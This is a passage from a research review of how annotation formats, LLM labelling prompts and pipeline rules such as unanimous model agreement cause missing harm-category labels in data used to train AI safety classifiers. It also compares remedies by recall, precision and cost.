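Mo and colleagues did not test this, so the damage to routing is inferred from how the system learns. The damage might not show in their published scores either. RouteGuard's largest version has an F1 score of 91.48 for unsafe conversations and an average of 70.99 across individual categories. The gap could come from mistakes by the system, mistakes in the labels or both. The category scores also cover only conversations labelled unsafe, so a harmful conversation whose only label was missing would not count towards them.

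A missed category could also lead a service to give users the wrong reason for blocking a request. If the classifier flagged the landlord message only for deception, the sender might drop the pretence and ask for the passcode again. This is also an inference, since none of these studies tracked what users did after a service blocked them.

Studies have partly shown how missing labels affect statistics about harm. When Kou and colleagues relabelled an existing test set with every category that applied, the counts changed more for some categories than for others, with clear shifts for hateful or violent content and for physical harm. The original labels could have misled anyone who used them to decide which harms were most common. Kern and colleagues also showed that label rates vary with the annotation form.

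These errors could also distort the totals and trends a company reports about its live traffic, though this is only an inference. Suppose 1,000 messages a month encourage self-harm, and the company estimates that number by adding up the classifier's scores. If 20% of those messages also contain hate speech and drugs, the estimate based on the earlier figures is about 690. If that share rises to 60%, the estimate falls to about 580. The company would report a 16% drop in self-harm messages even though the actual number had not changed.

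## When language models do the labelling

Language models now assign many of the harm labels used to train safety classifiers. The prompt is still an annotation instrument, and the wording and format of its questions can change the labels a model assigns, even though a model doesn't get bored after a thousand messages or rush for per-item pay.

### Three pipelines and their formats

Ghosh and colleagues used language models because their human annotators had labelled whole conversations. The annotators could mark a conversation unsafe because the user asked for something harmful, even if the chatbot refused. When they had marked a conversation unsafe, three models judged the response separately. Each model returned a verdict and, if the response was unsafe, a list of harm categories, so a missing category is as ambiguous as a blank on a check-all form.

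The models' verdicts were useful training data. Classifiers trained on them had F1 scores of 0.77 and 0.85 on two tests of chatbot responses, compared with 0.51 and 0.52 for classifiers trained on the verdicts for whole conversations. But Ghosh and colleagues chose the models and the prompt by comparing their safe/unsafe verdicts with an existing classifier's on 2,000 examples. A prompt could do well on that test and still produce incomplete lists of harms.

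Ghosh and colleagues kept every category that any of three models listed, but this rule can't recover a harm that all three miss. They dropped a fourth model whose labels correlated strongly with those of two others, which suggests that models' judgments may well overlap.

*GLiGuard* used a single model, GPT-4.1, and a stricter format. The prompt contained a text, a statement that it was unsafe and an instruction to choose one of 14 harm categories. Texts labelled safe in the original dataset were automatically labelled "benign". The landlord message could fit both "unethical conduct" and "privacy violation", but GPT-4.1 would have had to choose one. The classifier trained on these labels can predict several categories at once, and its training treats each category as a separate yes/no question. Every category that GPT-4.1 didn't choose therefore counts as a "no". A better labelling model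 would not fix this, because the format allows only one harm category per text.

Mo and colleagues used three models from different companies: Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku. Each model gave a verdict and listed any of 15 categories that applied. Mo and colleagues accepted a label only if all three models agreed on both the verdict and the categories, which happened for 20,133 of the 32,460 examples (62%). Human annotators decided the other 12,327.

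This rule catches omissions well if the models make them independently. Suppose a message contains an obvious harm and a subtle one, and each of the three models lists the subtle one half the time. All three list it in 12.5% of such messages and all three omit it in another 12.5%. The remaining 75% go to a person. But if the models all overlook the subtle harm in the same half of the messages, none go to a person, and half of all the messages get incomplete labels.

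Some evidence suggests that models share a tendency to give the default answer. *MultiSoc-4D*, a 2026 study of Bengali social media comments, found that labelling models often defaulted to "Other", "Neutral" or "No". The models labelled 1.85% of comments as hateful, compared with 9.2% in the human labels, and agreed closely with one another only on the default answers. If every model tends to answer "no", unanimous agreement is weak evidence that a label should be left blank.

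Models can also differ in how many categories they list. For *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Llama Guard 3 label English prompts and responses, and used a third model to settle disagreements. The third model tended to include categories, so the final labels contained more of them than either of the first two models had given. When they later tested Llama Guard 3 as a classifier, it usually predicted only one category, while their own classifiers predicted several. They also copied the English labels to translations in 16 other languages, so a category missing from an English label was missing in all 17 languages.

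### The same tweets with twelve prompts

Reiter and colleagues, who had seven language models label the 3,000 tweets from the five-form experiment, varied three things about the prompt:

- The prompt asked about both labels together, with either offensive language or hate speech first, or about each label in a separate prompt.
- It contained one tweet or six.
- It asked for labels alone, or for labels with a confidence score from 0 to 100%.

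This gave 12 designs. Each model labelled every tweet three times with each design, for a total of 755,999 usable answers per label.

Median agreement was 0.91 across repeated runs and 0.76 across designs, but only 0.54 with the human majority. The share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%, depending on the model and design.

Asking about both labels together, with offensive language first, raised the rate for offensive language by an average of 2.7 percentage points. Putting six tweets in one prompt lowered it by 5.9 points. These averages hide large differences between models:

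| Model | Both labels together: offensive language | Both labels together: hate speech | Six tweets at once: offensive language | Six tweets at once: hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | +6.8 | −5.5 | −4.5 | −3.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.2 | +1.4 | −0.1 | +3.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +3.2 | +11.7 | −5.5 | +8.8 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | +0.3 | −2.6 | +0.3 | −2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +6.4 | −1.4 | −20.0 | +11.0 |
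| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.1 | +4.9 | −5.3 | −4.2 |
| Llama 4 | +2.0 | +7.5 | −5.9 | −0.8 |
| Average | +2.7 | +2.3 | −5.9 | +1.8 |

The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, strongly affected some averages. Without it, the drop in the offensive language rate from grouping tweets would be 3.5 points. It was also the only model whose labels often changed between identical runs. But larger models' labelling rates also shifted in opposite directions. Grouping tweets raised the hate speech rate in three models and lowered it in four, so no single correction would work for all of them.

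Grouping cuts the cost of labelling by about 76%. *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (2026) argues for putting several texts and several questions in one prompt for this reason. Grouping is therefore likely to be common.

Reiter and colleagues point out that showing both labels together had the opposite effect on people, lowering their rate for offensive language by 6.0 points. But people had a check-all list and could leave a box blank, while the models had to write a positive or negative code for each label. The human list also put hate speech first. When the prompt did the same, the models' rate for offensive language rose by only 1.1 points. The prompt was closer to two yes/no questions on one screen, a format the human experiment didn't include. We can't tell how much of the contrast comes from the format and how much from the difference between people and models.

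Averaged across designs, the models applied the offensive language label to about 79% of the tweets, while people applied it in 52–59% of their annotations. *MultiSoc-4D* found that models undercounted hateful comments, but this result suggests that models don't have a general tendency to give too few labels.

### What a design effect of 76.7 means

Researchers often label a sample of texts to estimate how common something is in a larger collection. With 3,000 tweets, the luck of which ones they happened to draw gives a margin of error of about ±1.5 percentage points for offensive language. Reiter and colleagues calculated how much this margin grows once it also covers the choice of prompt and model:

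| Sources of uncertainty included | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Which tweets are in the sample | ±1.5 points | ±1.7 points |
| Also differences between repeated runs | ±1.6 points | ±1.8 points |
| Also the design of the prompt | ±11.1 points | ±11.4 points |
| Also the choice of model | ±12.8 points | ±17.7 points |

A design effect is the total variance divided by the variance from sampling alone. It was 76.7 for offensive language and 110.6 for hate speech. Margins of error scale with the square root of variance, so they are about 9 and 10 times as wide as sampling alone would make them. The estimates are as uncertain as those from random samples with no labelling problems of about 39 tweets for offensive language and 27 for hate speech.

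The design effect also grows with sample size, because labelling more tweets reduces the sampling variance but not the variance from prompts and models. For offensive language, the same models and prompts would give a design effect of about 9 with 300 tweets and about 760 with 30,000. A project with a very large dataset could therefore report a tiny margin of error that leaves out nearly all of the uncertainty.

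Reiter and colleagues compare these figures with design effects of 13 to 15 for the human forms. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because the models' figures include the effect of choosing between seven models. For a project that has already chosen its model, the figures are 57.7 and 45.5. Models were moderately more sensitive to the design than people were. The fairest comparison leaves out the prompts that asked for confidence, since nobody asked the human annotators for it. The rate for offensive language then varied 1.4 times as much across prompts as across human forms, and the rate for hate speech 1.9 times as much.

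### Whether confidence identifies unstable labels

A project might want to send a person the labels that would change under another prompt. Reiter and colleagues conclude that looking for low confidence scores can't replace comparing designs. Asking models for their confidence changed the labels, raising the rate for offensive language by 2.3 points and lowering the rate for hate speech by 1.0. Confidence also depended on the design, and for offensive language it fell by an average of 6.6 points when tweets came in groups of six. The scores matched the models' own repeated answers much better than human judgments.

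Their detailed results are more encouraging than this conclusion. They measured how well low confidence picked out the tweets whose label changed between designs, using the AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.93 on both labels for GPT-5.4, but 0.71 on offensive language and 0.68 on hate speech for Llama 3.1 8B. Low confidence is a useful warning that a label may change with the design in some models, and a poor one in others. It can't show whether another prompt would produce more labels or fewer, or which prompt's labels are closer to the truth.

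The experiment has other limits. It used two labels, both subjective, so it can't show how a model handles a list of 14 or 24 harms. Reiter and colleagues kept the wording fixed and didn't test prompts that ask a model to reason before answering. They tested no Claude or Gemini models, although Mo and colleagues relied on both. They also didn't train classifiers on the labels, so it remains unknown whether the differences between prompts would affect a classifier's mistakes.

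### How a model writes a list of labels

When a prompt asks for every applicable category in a long taxonomy, a language model writes the list one piece at a time. At each step it gives every possible continuation a probability, and these probabilities add up to 100%. If "Deception" gets 95%, the other categories can share at most 5%, even if the message clearly contains a threat as well. A 2% probability for "Threat" measures how likely "Threat" is to be the next word, not how likely the message is to contain a threat.

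In *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently*, Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues (2025) examined these probabilities in several versions of Llama 3. The tasks included labelling emotions in tweets and moral values in Reddit comments. In larger models and those with extra training, one label usually got nearly all the probability at the first step. Once the model had written that label, another one dominated the next step. Ma and colleagues conclude that the models choose one label at a time instead of judging the whole set together.

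A model can strongly favour one label at the first step and still list others later, but the first step gives little information about the rest of the list. On the tweets, the second most probable label at the first step failed to come next between 48% and 69% of the time, depending on the model. When it didn't come next, it usually never appeared, even though the model went on to write other labels.

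The probabilities also looked similar whether the model was about to stop or add another label, so a developer can't easily use them to spot a list that ended too soon. The second labels on the lists were less accurate than the first, which fits the idea that models write the most obvious label first.

Ma and colleagues put ten worked examples in each prompt and varied how many had more than one label. The share of the models' answers with several labels roughly followed the share of such examples. The researchers suspect that single-label tasks dominated the models' training, so a prompt has to make it very clear that several labels are allowed.

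If harm labelling works the same way, the examples in a prompt could partly determine how often harms seem to occur together. In the benchmark by Mo and colleagues, about 35% of unsafe examples have more than one category. A model might assign multiple categories too rarely if only one in ten of the prompt's examples has several, and too often if eight in ten do. None of the studies described here tested this on a harm taxonomy, but doing so would take few resources.

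### Asking a model about each label separately

With people, separate yes/no questions nearly always produce more labels than a list. Ma and colleagues tried something similar with models by showing one label at a time and asking whether it was reasonable. They also tested a method that still lets the model write a list, but scores each label by the highest probability it reached at any step. The table gives the average F1 per example:

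| Model and task | Labels on the model's list | Each label asked separately | Highest probability at any step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, emotions | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3 70B, moral values | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3 8B, emotions | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3 8B, moral values | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.39 |

Separate questions did better than the list in only one of the four comparisons. Each test used 200 examples, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance, but the results show no consistent benefit. Separate questions did much better on a measure that penalises confident mistakes, but that comparison was unfair to the list because the researchers treated every label on it as almost certain and every other label as almost impossible.

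The wording of the separate questions mattered too. Ma and colleagues asked whether a label was "reasonable" because plain "yes" and "no" answers sometimes led the model to accept only the better of two labels that both applied. So even a yes/no format doesn't guarantee that a model will judge each label independently.

Other comparisons are also mixed. *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) compared asking a yes/no question for each label with asking for one structured answer covering all the labels, and neither format was consistently more accurate. In *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026), scoring each label separately worked far better than asking for a list, including on Jigsaw, a dataset of toxic comments. But that study used a diffusion language model, which fills in blanks in a text instead of writing from left to right. The model's lists failed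 partly because it repeated labels or wrote fragments of label names that the software couldn't match.

Separate questions also cost more, because a taxonomy with 24 categories requires 24 queries per message unless all 24 questions go in a single prompt.

### Whether models satisfice

Survey researchers use satisficing to explain how respondents' effort affects their answers. Li (2025), in *Old Experience Helps*, applies the idea to language models, comparing a model that relies on familiar patterns instead of analysing a text to a respondent who gives the first answer that seems good enough. Li therefore adapted three checks from surveys: changing which letter went with each option, moving the options around with their letters attached, and reversing the question to ask which category was *not* right.

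Li had three sizes of Llama 3.1 sort 816 biomedical papers into three types of contribution. Between 5% and 25% of the labels changed under these checks. Labels changed most often with the smallest model and, generally, for the rarest type of paper. This fits Krosnick's theory that people satisfice more when they are less able or the task is harder.

But the same pattern would appear if the models were simply uncertain. When two options are almost tied, any small change to the prompt can change which one the model chooses. The reversed question may also just be harder to answer. Li offers another explanation for order effects, unrelated to effort. These models process text from left to right, so earlier options affect how they process later ones, but not the reverse. For the rarest type of paper, labels that changed were sometimes more accurate than those that stayed the same, so a stable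 answer isn't necessarily a careful one. Each paper had only one correct type, so the experiment can't show whether models leave out second labels.

Motivation is the part of Krosnick's theory that fits models least well. A model that handles each message in a separate query doesn't remember the previous thousand, so it can't tire of them or learn that answering "safe" saves work. If it answers directly, it does about the same amount of computation for each word it writes, however hard the message is, so it's unclear what effort it would be saving.

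Some newer models can reason at length before they answer, and users can often set how much, which is the closest equivalent to varying a person's effort. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tested this setting on six models that answered surveys as if they were human respondents. More reasoning raised the overall score of three models and lowered that of the other three. In one of the six, the setting changed the answers no more than a repeated run would. If too little effort were the main problem, more reasoning should have helped more consistently, though the result could be different for harm labels.

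*Are Multimodal Large Language Models Good Annotators for Image Tagging?* (2026) found that labels improved substantially with more carefully designed prompts, such as one telling the model to examine an image carefully. This looks like the effect of motivating a person, although the wording may have helped for other reasons. However, *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) found that reversing an answer scale shifted a small model's average answers by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Order effects in people are generally modest, so a small model can show a human bias much more strongly than people do.

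The evidence that language models and human annotators produce similar output is stronger than the evidence that they do so for the same reasons. Survey research is still a good source of tests for models, because order, grouping and format clearly change their labels. It is less reliable for predicting the direction of those changes or how to fix them. Better pay or a shorter shift might help a tired annotator, while a model that lists too few harms may need different examples in its prompt.

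Human satisficing could still affect a model's labels. Language models learn partly from data labelled by people, and if those people often stopped after one category, a model could learn to give short lists even though doing so saves it no effort. Ma and colleagues' suspicion about single-label training data is compatible with this, but nobody has traced a model's omissions back to the annotators it learned from.

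## Annotation designs that recover missing labels

Methods that correct for missing labels during training depend on guesses about which labels are missing. A project can avoid some of this guesswork by changing how it collects labels. Most of the designs below target annotators who stop early or never consider a category. They help less when annotators misunderstand a definition, and some of them add false labels.

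### Asking about every category

The most direct remedy is to ask a yes/no question about each label. This format usually produced more yeses than a list, both in surveys and in the tweet experiment by Kern and colleagues. It takes longer, and some of the extra yeses may be false.

A project can put all the questions in a grid or show them one at a time. Lewis and Sauro, in *Comparing Select-All-That-Apply with Two Yes/No Item Formats*, argue that this choice may explain why some survey experiments find a gap and others don't. In their tests with shopping websites, a grid produced the same figures as a check-all list, and separate questions produced slightly higher ones. They add that the larger gaps in earlier research came from separate questions. But that pattern depends partly on the arithmetic error described earlier, and Thomas and Klein found a gap of about 7 points with grids.

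Nobody has compared a grid of yes/no questions with one question per screen for harm labels. In the tweet experiment, every form that beat the list showed one question per screen. A grid is quicker, but annotators can easily click straight down the "no" column. Lewis and Sauro recommend grids when a survey needs yes/no answers. Their respondents preferred the list to the grid by 72.1% to 13.4% and to separate questions by 61.9% to 16.5%. Annotators using the form for weeks might feel more strongly. Three or four related questions per screen, with the message still visible, would be a reasonable compromise to test.

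Annotators should see the category questions whether they judge the message safe or unsafe, so that answering "safe" doesn't save any work. One way to do this is to leave out the overall safe/unsafe question and count a message as unsafe if any category gets a "yes".

Asking about every category makes harmless messages as slow to label as harmful ones, and false yeses accumulate. With 14 categories, if an annotator wrongly says "yes" to 2% of those that don't apply, about 25% of harmless messages will get at least one harm label. Asking for the verdict after the category questions would catch some of these errors, because a second person could review any message marked "safe" that also has a harm label.

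An explicit "none of these" box requires much less work from annotators. If the form requires at least one tick, the project can distinguish messages that annotators judged harmless from those they skipped. The box doesn't help recover second harms, though. After an annotator ticks "Deception", a blank beside another harm could still mean either that the harm is absent or that the annotator didn't consider it. The box also lets annotators skip a long list with one click. The list in the tweet experiment had a "neither" option and still produced the fewest labels.

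A "none of these" box for each group of related categories might work better. An annotator would have to respond separately to the violence, deception and privacy groups, which would take three or four clicks instead of 14. This idea is untested, and annotators could still overlook a category within a group.

### Splitting the taxonomy

Another option is to give each annotator only a few categories and combine the results. Stureborg, Dhingra and Yang (2023) tested several ways to do this in *Interface Design for Crowdsourcing Hierarchical Multi-Label Text Annotations*. MTurk workers labelled 200 passages from anti-vaccination websites using 5 broad concerns and 19 specific ones. The broad concern "Untrustworthy actors", for example, includes incompetence, profit motives, censorship and conspiracy. The workers first reviewed the definitions, practised on ten passages with feedback and took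 a short exam. Three researchers agreed on the correct labels, after initially disagreeing on 45% of the passages.

Stureborg and colleagues spent the same amount on each of six interfaces and scored the workers' labels by precision, recall and F1.

| Interface | What a worker saw | Workers | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | All 19 specific concerns | 10 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
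| Nested list | All the broad concerns; ticking one unlocked its specific concerns | 7 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Split by topic | The specific concerns under one broad concern | 41 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Split at random | About a fifth of the specific concerns | 37 | 0.23 | 0.61 | 0.34 |
| Split, yes/no first | One broad concern; "yes" opened its specific concerns | 29 | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Two stages | A list of the broad concerns; further tasks then covered the specific concerns under each one ticked | 33 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.56 |

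The two-stage interface had the highest F1 for individual workers. When Stureborg and colleagues took a majority vote of three workers, the nested list did best, with an F1 of 0.70, and the differences between interfaces shrank. They plot how long workers spent on each passage but don't report average times.

When the taxonomy was split, workers who saw only some of the concerns had higher recall than those who saw them all, and they marked more concerns per passage (1.5 versus 0.9). But more of their labels were wrong. Stureborg and colleagues suggest that workers may want to select something on every passage, which leads to mistakes when they have few options.

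Dividing the categories among annotators at random gave the worst precision and F1, probably because seeing related concerns together helps people tell them apart. In a harm taxonomy, harassment and hate should therefore go to the same annotator.

The results for the two complete lists depend on only 17 people. Pay may also have affected the comparison. Workers earned about 22 cents per passage on the complete lists but about 4 cents on the split forms, where they judged fewer concerns. Those on the split forms therefore had more reason to read quickly.

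### The hidden omissions in the two-stage design

The two-stage interface, which looks attractive for a long harm taxonomy, has a misleading recall of 0.66. First-stage workers found only 47% of the broad concerns, based on the average of the five published scores. The scores for specific concerns appear to cover only passages that reached the second stage, where workers found 72% on average. If one first-stage worker decided which passages went forward, the process would find only about a third of the specific concerns (0.47 × 0.72).

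The design makes the second stage more precise. Filtering raised the share of correct labels among those shown to workers from 3% to 13%. On passages that workers labelled under both designs, filtering had precision 6.7 points higher than the topic split and almost the same recall. A harm project could use the design if the first stage were very unlikely to miss anything, but a check-all list of broad harms is a poor choice for that stage.

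Stureborg and colleagues left out a separate yes/no question for every concern because of the cost. However, two of their interfaces did ask about the same five broad concerns in different formats. The two-stage interface used a check-all list, and the "yes/no first" interface asked about one concern at a time. These are the averages of the published scores:

| Format for the five broad concerns | Precision | Recall | F1 |
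|---|---|---|---|
| Check-all list | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Yes/no, one concern at a time | 0.33 | 0.77 | 0.44 |

Comparing the yes/no questions with the list gives the most direct evidence here on whether annotators' extra yeses are correct, though Stureborg and colleagues don't make this comparison. The yes/no questions recovered many of the concerns that the list missed, even though answering "yes" led to more questions. But they also produced so many false yeses that overall accuracy fell.

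The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of format, because the yes/no workers also focused on one concern at a time and earned less per reading. The passages were also vague, and workers might give fewer false yeses for a sharply defined category such as malware. Still, switching a harm project to yes/no questions will probably add false labels as well as recover missing ones.

### Splitting or repeating

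Every additional annotator has to read the text again, so splitting the questions adds the most work when the examples are long. *Much Ado About Time* (2016) tested this on 140 videos with 52 questions about each. Workers who answered one question per viewing found 56.3% of the correct labels, compared with 45.0% for workers who answered all 52 at once. But a full set of answers took 8.61 minutes per video with single questions and 1.10 minutes with all the questions together. Asking everything at once also improved precision.

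*Much Ado About Time* concludes that asking many questions at once finds more labels in the same total time, because several people can each go through the whole set. If their omissions were independent, two people who each found 45% of the labels would together find 70% in about 2.2 minutes. Using several people recovers labels missed through random lapses, but it helps much less if everyone overlooks the same subtle harm or stops before the bottom of the same list.

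Sound recordings raise a similar problem. In *Crowdsourcing Multi-label Audio Annotation Tasks with Citizen Scientists*, Cartwright, Dove and colleagues (2019) note that workers can quickly label a recording for one type of sound, but this is hard to scale to many types. According to Stureborg and colleagues, the study found that labelling every type in one pass can be up to nine times as fast as labelling one type at a time. Splitting the task should add less time for one-line prompts than for recordings or long conversations, since annotators can reread a short prompt in seconds.

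### Reordering the list and checking the blanks

Showing each annotator the categories in a random order addresses the effect of position. As the earlier example showed, this spreads omissions more evenly across categories but doesn't necessarily reduce them. It is easy to implement in software, but annotators who get a new order for every message can't learn where each category is. Keeping one order per person solves this, and a small team can rotate the starting point so that each category appears near the top equally often.

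Stureborg and colleagues didn't vary the order of a complete list, but the poor result for the random split suggests that a complete shuffle might also make similar categories harder to compare. A project could instead keep related categories together, shuffling the groups and then the categories within each group.

A second pass can recover omitted labels. Another annotator reads the message and answers yes or no for each category the first person left blank. This can't remove false ticks, and the first person's choices may influence the checker. Someone who sees that "Deception" is already ticked might treat it as the main harm and dismiss a threat in the same message as part of it. Hiding the ticks helps only a little, because the checker can infer them from the categories missing from the list.

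Checkers need to see all the blank categories. *When VLMs Meet Image Classification* (2025) criticises checks in which MTurk workers reviewed only images where software disagreed with the existing label. The workers could choose the existing label, the software's suggestion, both or neither. This can catch a wrong label, but it often can't catch a missing label when many other labels might apply. A harm project that asked checkers only about the categories a model suggested could miss applicable categories for the same reason.

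### Encouraging more careful work

Projects can also try to increase annotators' effort without changing the questions. Shorter sessions are meant to limit fatigue, but the evidence of fatigue is modest. Label rates fell slightly during a session in the follow-up to the tweet experiments. Workers in the vaccine study performed about as well after 160 passages as at the start. Neither study followed people over weeks of full-time work.

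Shorter sessions add little overhead if the same people come back the next day, but more if the project has to recruit and train new ones. Across the six interfaces in the vaccine study, practice examples and attention checks required extra annotations equal to 28% to 56% of the number of useful ones. Many workers also started the training but never labelled a real passage.

Another approach is to prompt people who answer too fast. Eckman and colleagues report that such prompts slowed down survey respondents without making them quit, and suggest trying them on annotators. The form could show a reminder when someone clicks "no" 14 times in three seconds. But slower answers aren't always more careful, since some MTurk workers do other things until a required minimum time has passed.

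For the same reason, projects should use response times to choose work for review, not to reject it automatically. In the emissions study by Beck and colleagues, people spent the same average time on tables they judged correctly as on those they judged incorrectly. Time per question may be more informative than time per message, because it can show when someone spends no time on the last five categories. Eckman and colleagues also mention recording mouse movements, but warn that this raises privacy concerns.

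### Questions with known answers

Projects often mix in test items to find out who is paying attention, and some of these items contain an explicit instruction. In the vaccine study, about one item in twenty told workers to choose the first option. Stureborg and colleagues banned anyone who failed and discarded everything that person had done since the last check they passed. These items catch people who don't read at all, but someone who reads the message and ignores the bottom half of the list will still pass.

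In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) studied test items that look like ordinary work. In their model, a company can't observe how much effort an annotator makes, so it pays a bonus to those who do well enough on a set of these "golden questions". They argue that the questions need clear answers, because a wrong answer to an ambiguous question isn't evidence of carelessness. They add that the questions should resemble the rest of the work, or annotators will save their effort for the test items.

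Golden questions are less precise than they seem, because annotators can adjust their effort to the test. Suppose a project hides 20 messages, each with a clear second harm, and pays a bonus to anyone who finds at least 14. Someone who finds 90% of such harms passes almost every time, but they could relax to 80% and still pass 91% of the time. With 100 messages and a pass mark of 70, someone who finds 80% passes over 99% of the time and can relax further.

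Liu and colleagues prove that, because annotators adjust their effort, the chance of wrongly denying a careful annotator the bonus falls only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of golden questions. Going from 20 questions to 80 would cut the chance by a factor of about 2.4. If effort were fixed, the chance would fall exponentially with n. Paying for each correct answer would make pay depend less on luck but give the company less control over the standard of work.

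Liu and colleagues then tried golden questions on 90 people recruited through Prolific. Each person chose the safer response in each of nine pairs of chatbot responses. Two of the nine pairs were test items, and getting both right earned a bonus worth half the base pay. Half of the participants saw an instruction in these two pairs to choose a particular response, while the others saw the same pairs without it.

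| Type of test item | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, if both test items were right | Accuracy if at least one was wrong | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 |
| Items with an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 |

The golden questions separated careful from careless annotators somewhat better, but with 45 people per group the 4-point difference could be due to chance. Everyone was offered the same bonus, so the experiment doesn't show that the bonus made anyone try harder. In the emissions study, a bonus for the most accurate annotators didn't affect accuracy. Golden questions are therefore better supported as a way to find careless annotators than as a way to motivate them.

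Detecting omissions with golden questions also requires different items. Liu and colleagues automatically selected the pairs for which a preference model's confidence was highest. For harm labels, that method would tend to select messages with one obvious harm, and an annotator who always ticks one box would do well on them. A project should instead choose messages in which experts agree on two or more harms, with some of those harms near the bottom of the list.

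The number of test items also matters. An annotator who finds only half of the second harms would pass a test with two such messages 25% of the time, but would find at least 14 out of 20 only about 6% of the time. Even with 20 messages, the test would barely measure whether annotators find the most subtle harms, because experts often disagree about those harms, which makes them poor golden questions.

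### Labels that a model fills in first

Many projects now have a language model suggest labels and ask people to correct them. A suggestion could remind an annotator of a category they would have missed, but it could also make them less likely to look for others. Surveys give reason to expect the second effect. Eckman and colleagues report that respondents who see their answer from an earlier survey tend to say it still applies, even when it no longer does.

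Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested language model suggestions on a task similar to multi-label harm annotation. They had 410 people label excerpts from community conversations in New York and Boston, selecting every theme that applied. The New York set had 20 themes, including vaccine hesitancy and the influence of family and friends. Some annotators worked without help. Others saw suggestions from GPT-4 or Llama 3.1 as text below the excerpt, or saw GPT-4's suggestions already highlighted on the form. Five people labelled each excerpt.

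Suggestions didn't save time. Annotators spent an average of 54 seconds per New York excerpt without help, 78 seconds with GPT-4's suggestions as text, and 66 seconds with the labels highlighted. Annotators with suggestions also had to rate how helpful they were, which may explain some of the increase. Eckman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which pre-filled labels made annotation more efficient, so the savings probably depend on the task.

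The suggestions had a much larger effect on the labels. Without help, a majority of annotators chose about 40% of the labels GPT-4 suggested. Among annotators who saw the suggestions, this rose to between 81% and 87%. Telling people that the suggestions came from an AI made little difference. With highlighted labels, full agreement among the five annotators rose from 8% to 38%, so anyone who used agreement to measure quality would have concluded that the labels were much better.

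Some of these additional labels may have been correct ones that annotators had missed. One theme, basing decisions on data, went from 4 excerpts to 19 when annotators saw GPT-4's suggestions as text. They may have overlooked the theme before, or they may have accepted it where it wasn't present. Schroeder and colleagues had no independent set of correct labels, so their experiment can't show which.

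They do show that a model scores higher when it is evaluated on labels it helped people choose. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against labels people chose without help and 0.79 against those chosen with its suggestions. Llama's rose from 0.44 to 0.79. A harm classifier tested this way could seem to find nearly every category because annotators had left out the ones it failed to suggest.

People also differ in how much they trust suggestions. In the emissions study, people who viewed AI more favourably accepted more wrong figures, and these attitudes predicted performance better than demographic factors did. Beck and colleagues also made the first three suggestions all correct for half of the annotators and all wrong for the other half, but this had no clear effect on how they handled the next seven. However, nobody told the annotators that the early suggestions were wrong, so training with feedback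 could still work.

For harm labels, pre-filled answers are riskiest on a check-all form. The annotator can submit the model's list with one click, and nothing draws attention to a category the model left out. It would be safer to collect the annotator's own answers first, then show the model's list and ask about any category where the two differ. The list can then remind annotators of categories they missed without influencing their first answers, but this design takes longer and won't catch a harm that both missed.

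### What 10,000 messages would cost

The costs of these designs depend mostly on how long people take to read a message and answer each question. Suppose a project has 10,000 messages and 14 harm categories, annotators earn $15 an hour, and one person gives each answer. Suppose also that reading a message takes 20 seconds and that answering takes as long as it did in the survey by Smyth and colleagues described earlier, where students spent 13 seconds on a check-all list of 14 items and 42 seconds on the same items in yes/no form.

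| Design | Average seconds per message | Total hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check-all list | 33 | 92 | $1,375 |
| Check-all list, plus yes/no questions on a random 1,000 messages | 39 | 109 | $1,633 |
| Yes/no questions for every category | 62 | 172 | $2,583 |
| Check-all list, plus a second person checking the blanks on unsafe messages | 65 | 182 | $2,727 |
| Yes/no questions, split between three people | 102 | 283 | $4,250 |

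The estimate in the fourth row is based on 55% of the messages being unsafe and having 13 blanks each. This design costs more than asking yes/no questions from the start because the second person has to read the message too, but it provides a second opinion on the messages most likely to have missing labels. Splitting the questions between three people adds 40 seconds of reading per message. With a different person for every category, the cost would reach about $13,400.

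Longer texts would widen these differences. If each item were a conversation that took two minutes to read, asking one person all the yes/no questions would take 22% more annotator time than the list, while splitting them among three people would take about three times as much time as the list.

Whether the full yes/no format is worth the money depends on how accurate the extra yeses are. Suppose the 5,500 unsafe messages contain 8,800 true labels, and annotators find 70% of them with the list and 90% with yes/no questions. The project would gain 1,760 correct labels for an extra $1,208, or about 69 cents each. But if the yes/no questions also led annotators to answer "yes" wrongly in 1% of the 131,200 cases where a category doesn't apply, they would add 1,312 false labels.

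### Using a yes/no subsample

The cheapest way to learn about omissions is to collect most labels with a list and ask yes/no questions about a random subsample, using different annotators. The project can then estimate the true label rate for each category:

estimated label rate = t × a + (1 − t) × b

Here t is the share of messages with a tick on the list, a is the share of those ticks that are correct, and b is the share of unticked messages that contain the harm. Suppose annotators tick privacy violations in 3% of the messages. In a subsample of 1,000, 30 messages are ticked, and 29 of them contain a violation. Of the 970 unticked messages, 20 also contain one. The estimated rate is 0.03 × 29/30 + 0.97 × 20/970 = 4.9%, or about 490 of the 10,000 messages, give or take 90.

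These figures assume that experts have reviewed the 50 or so messages that received the label on either form. Without that review, the 20 extra yeses could all be careless clicks.

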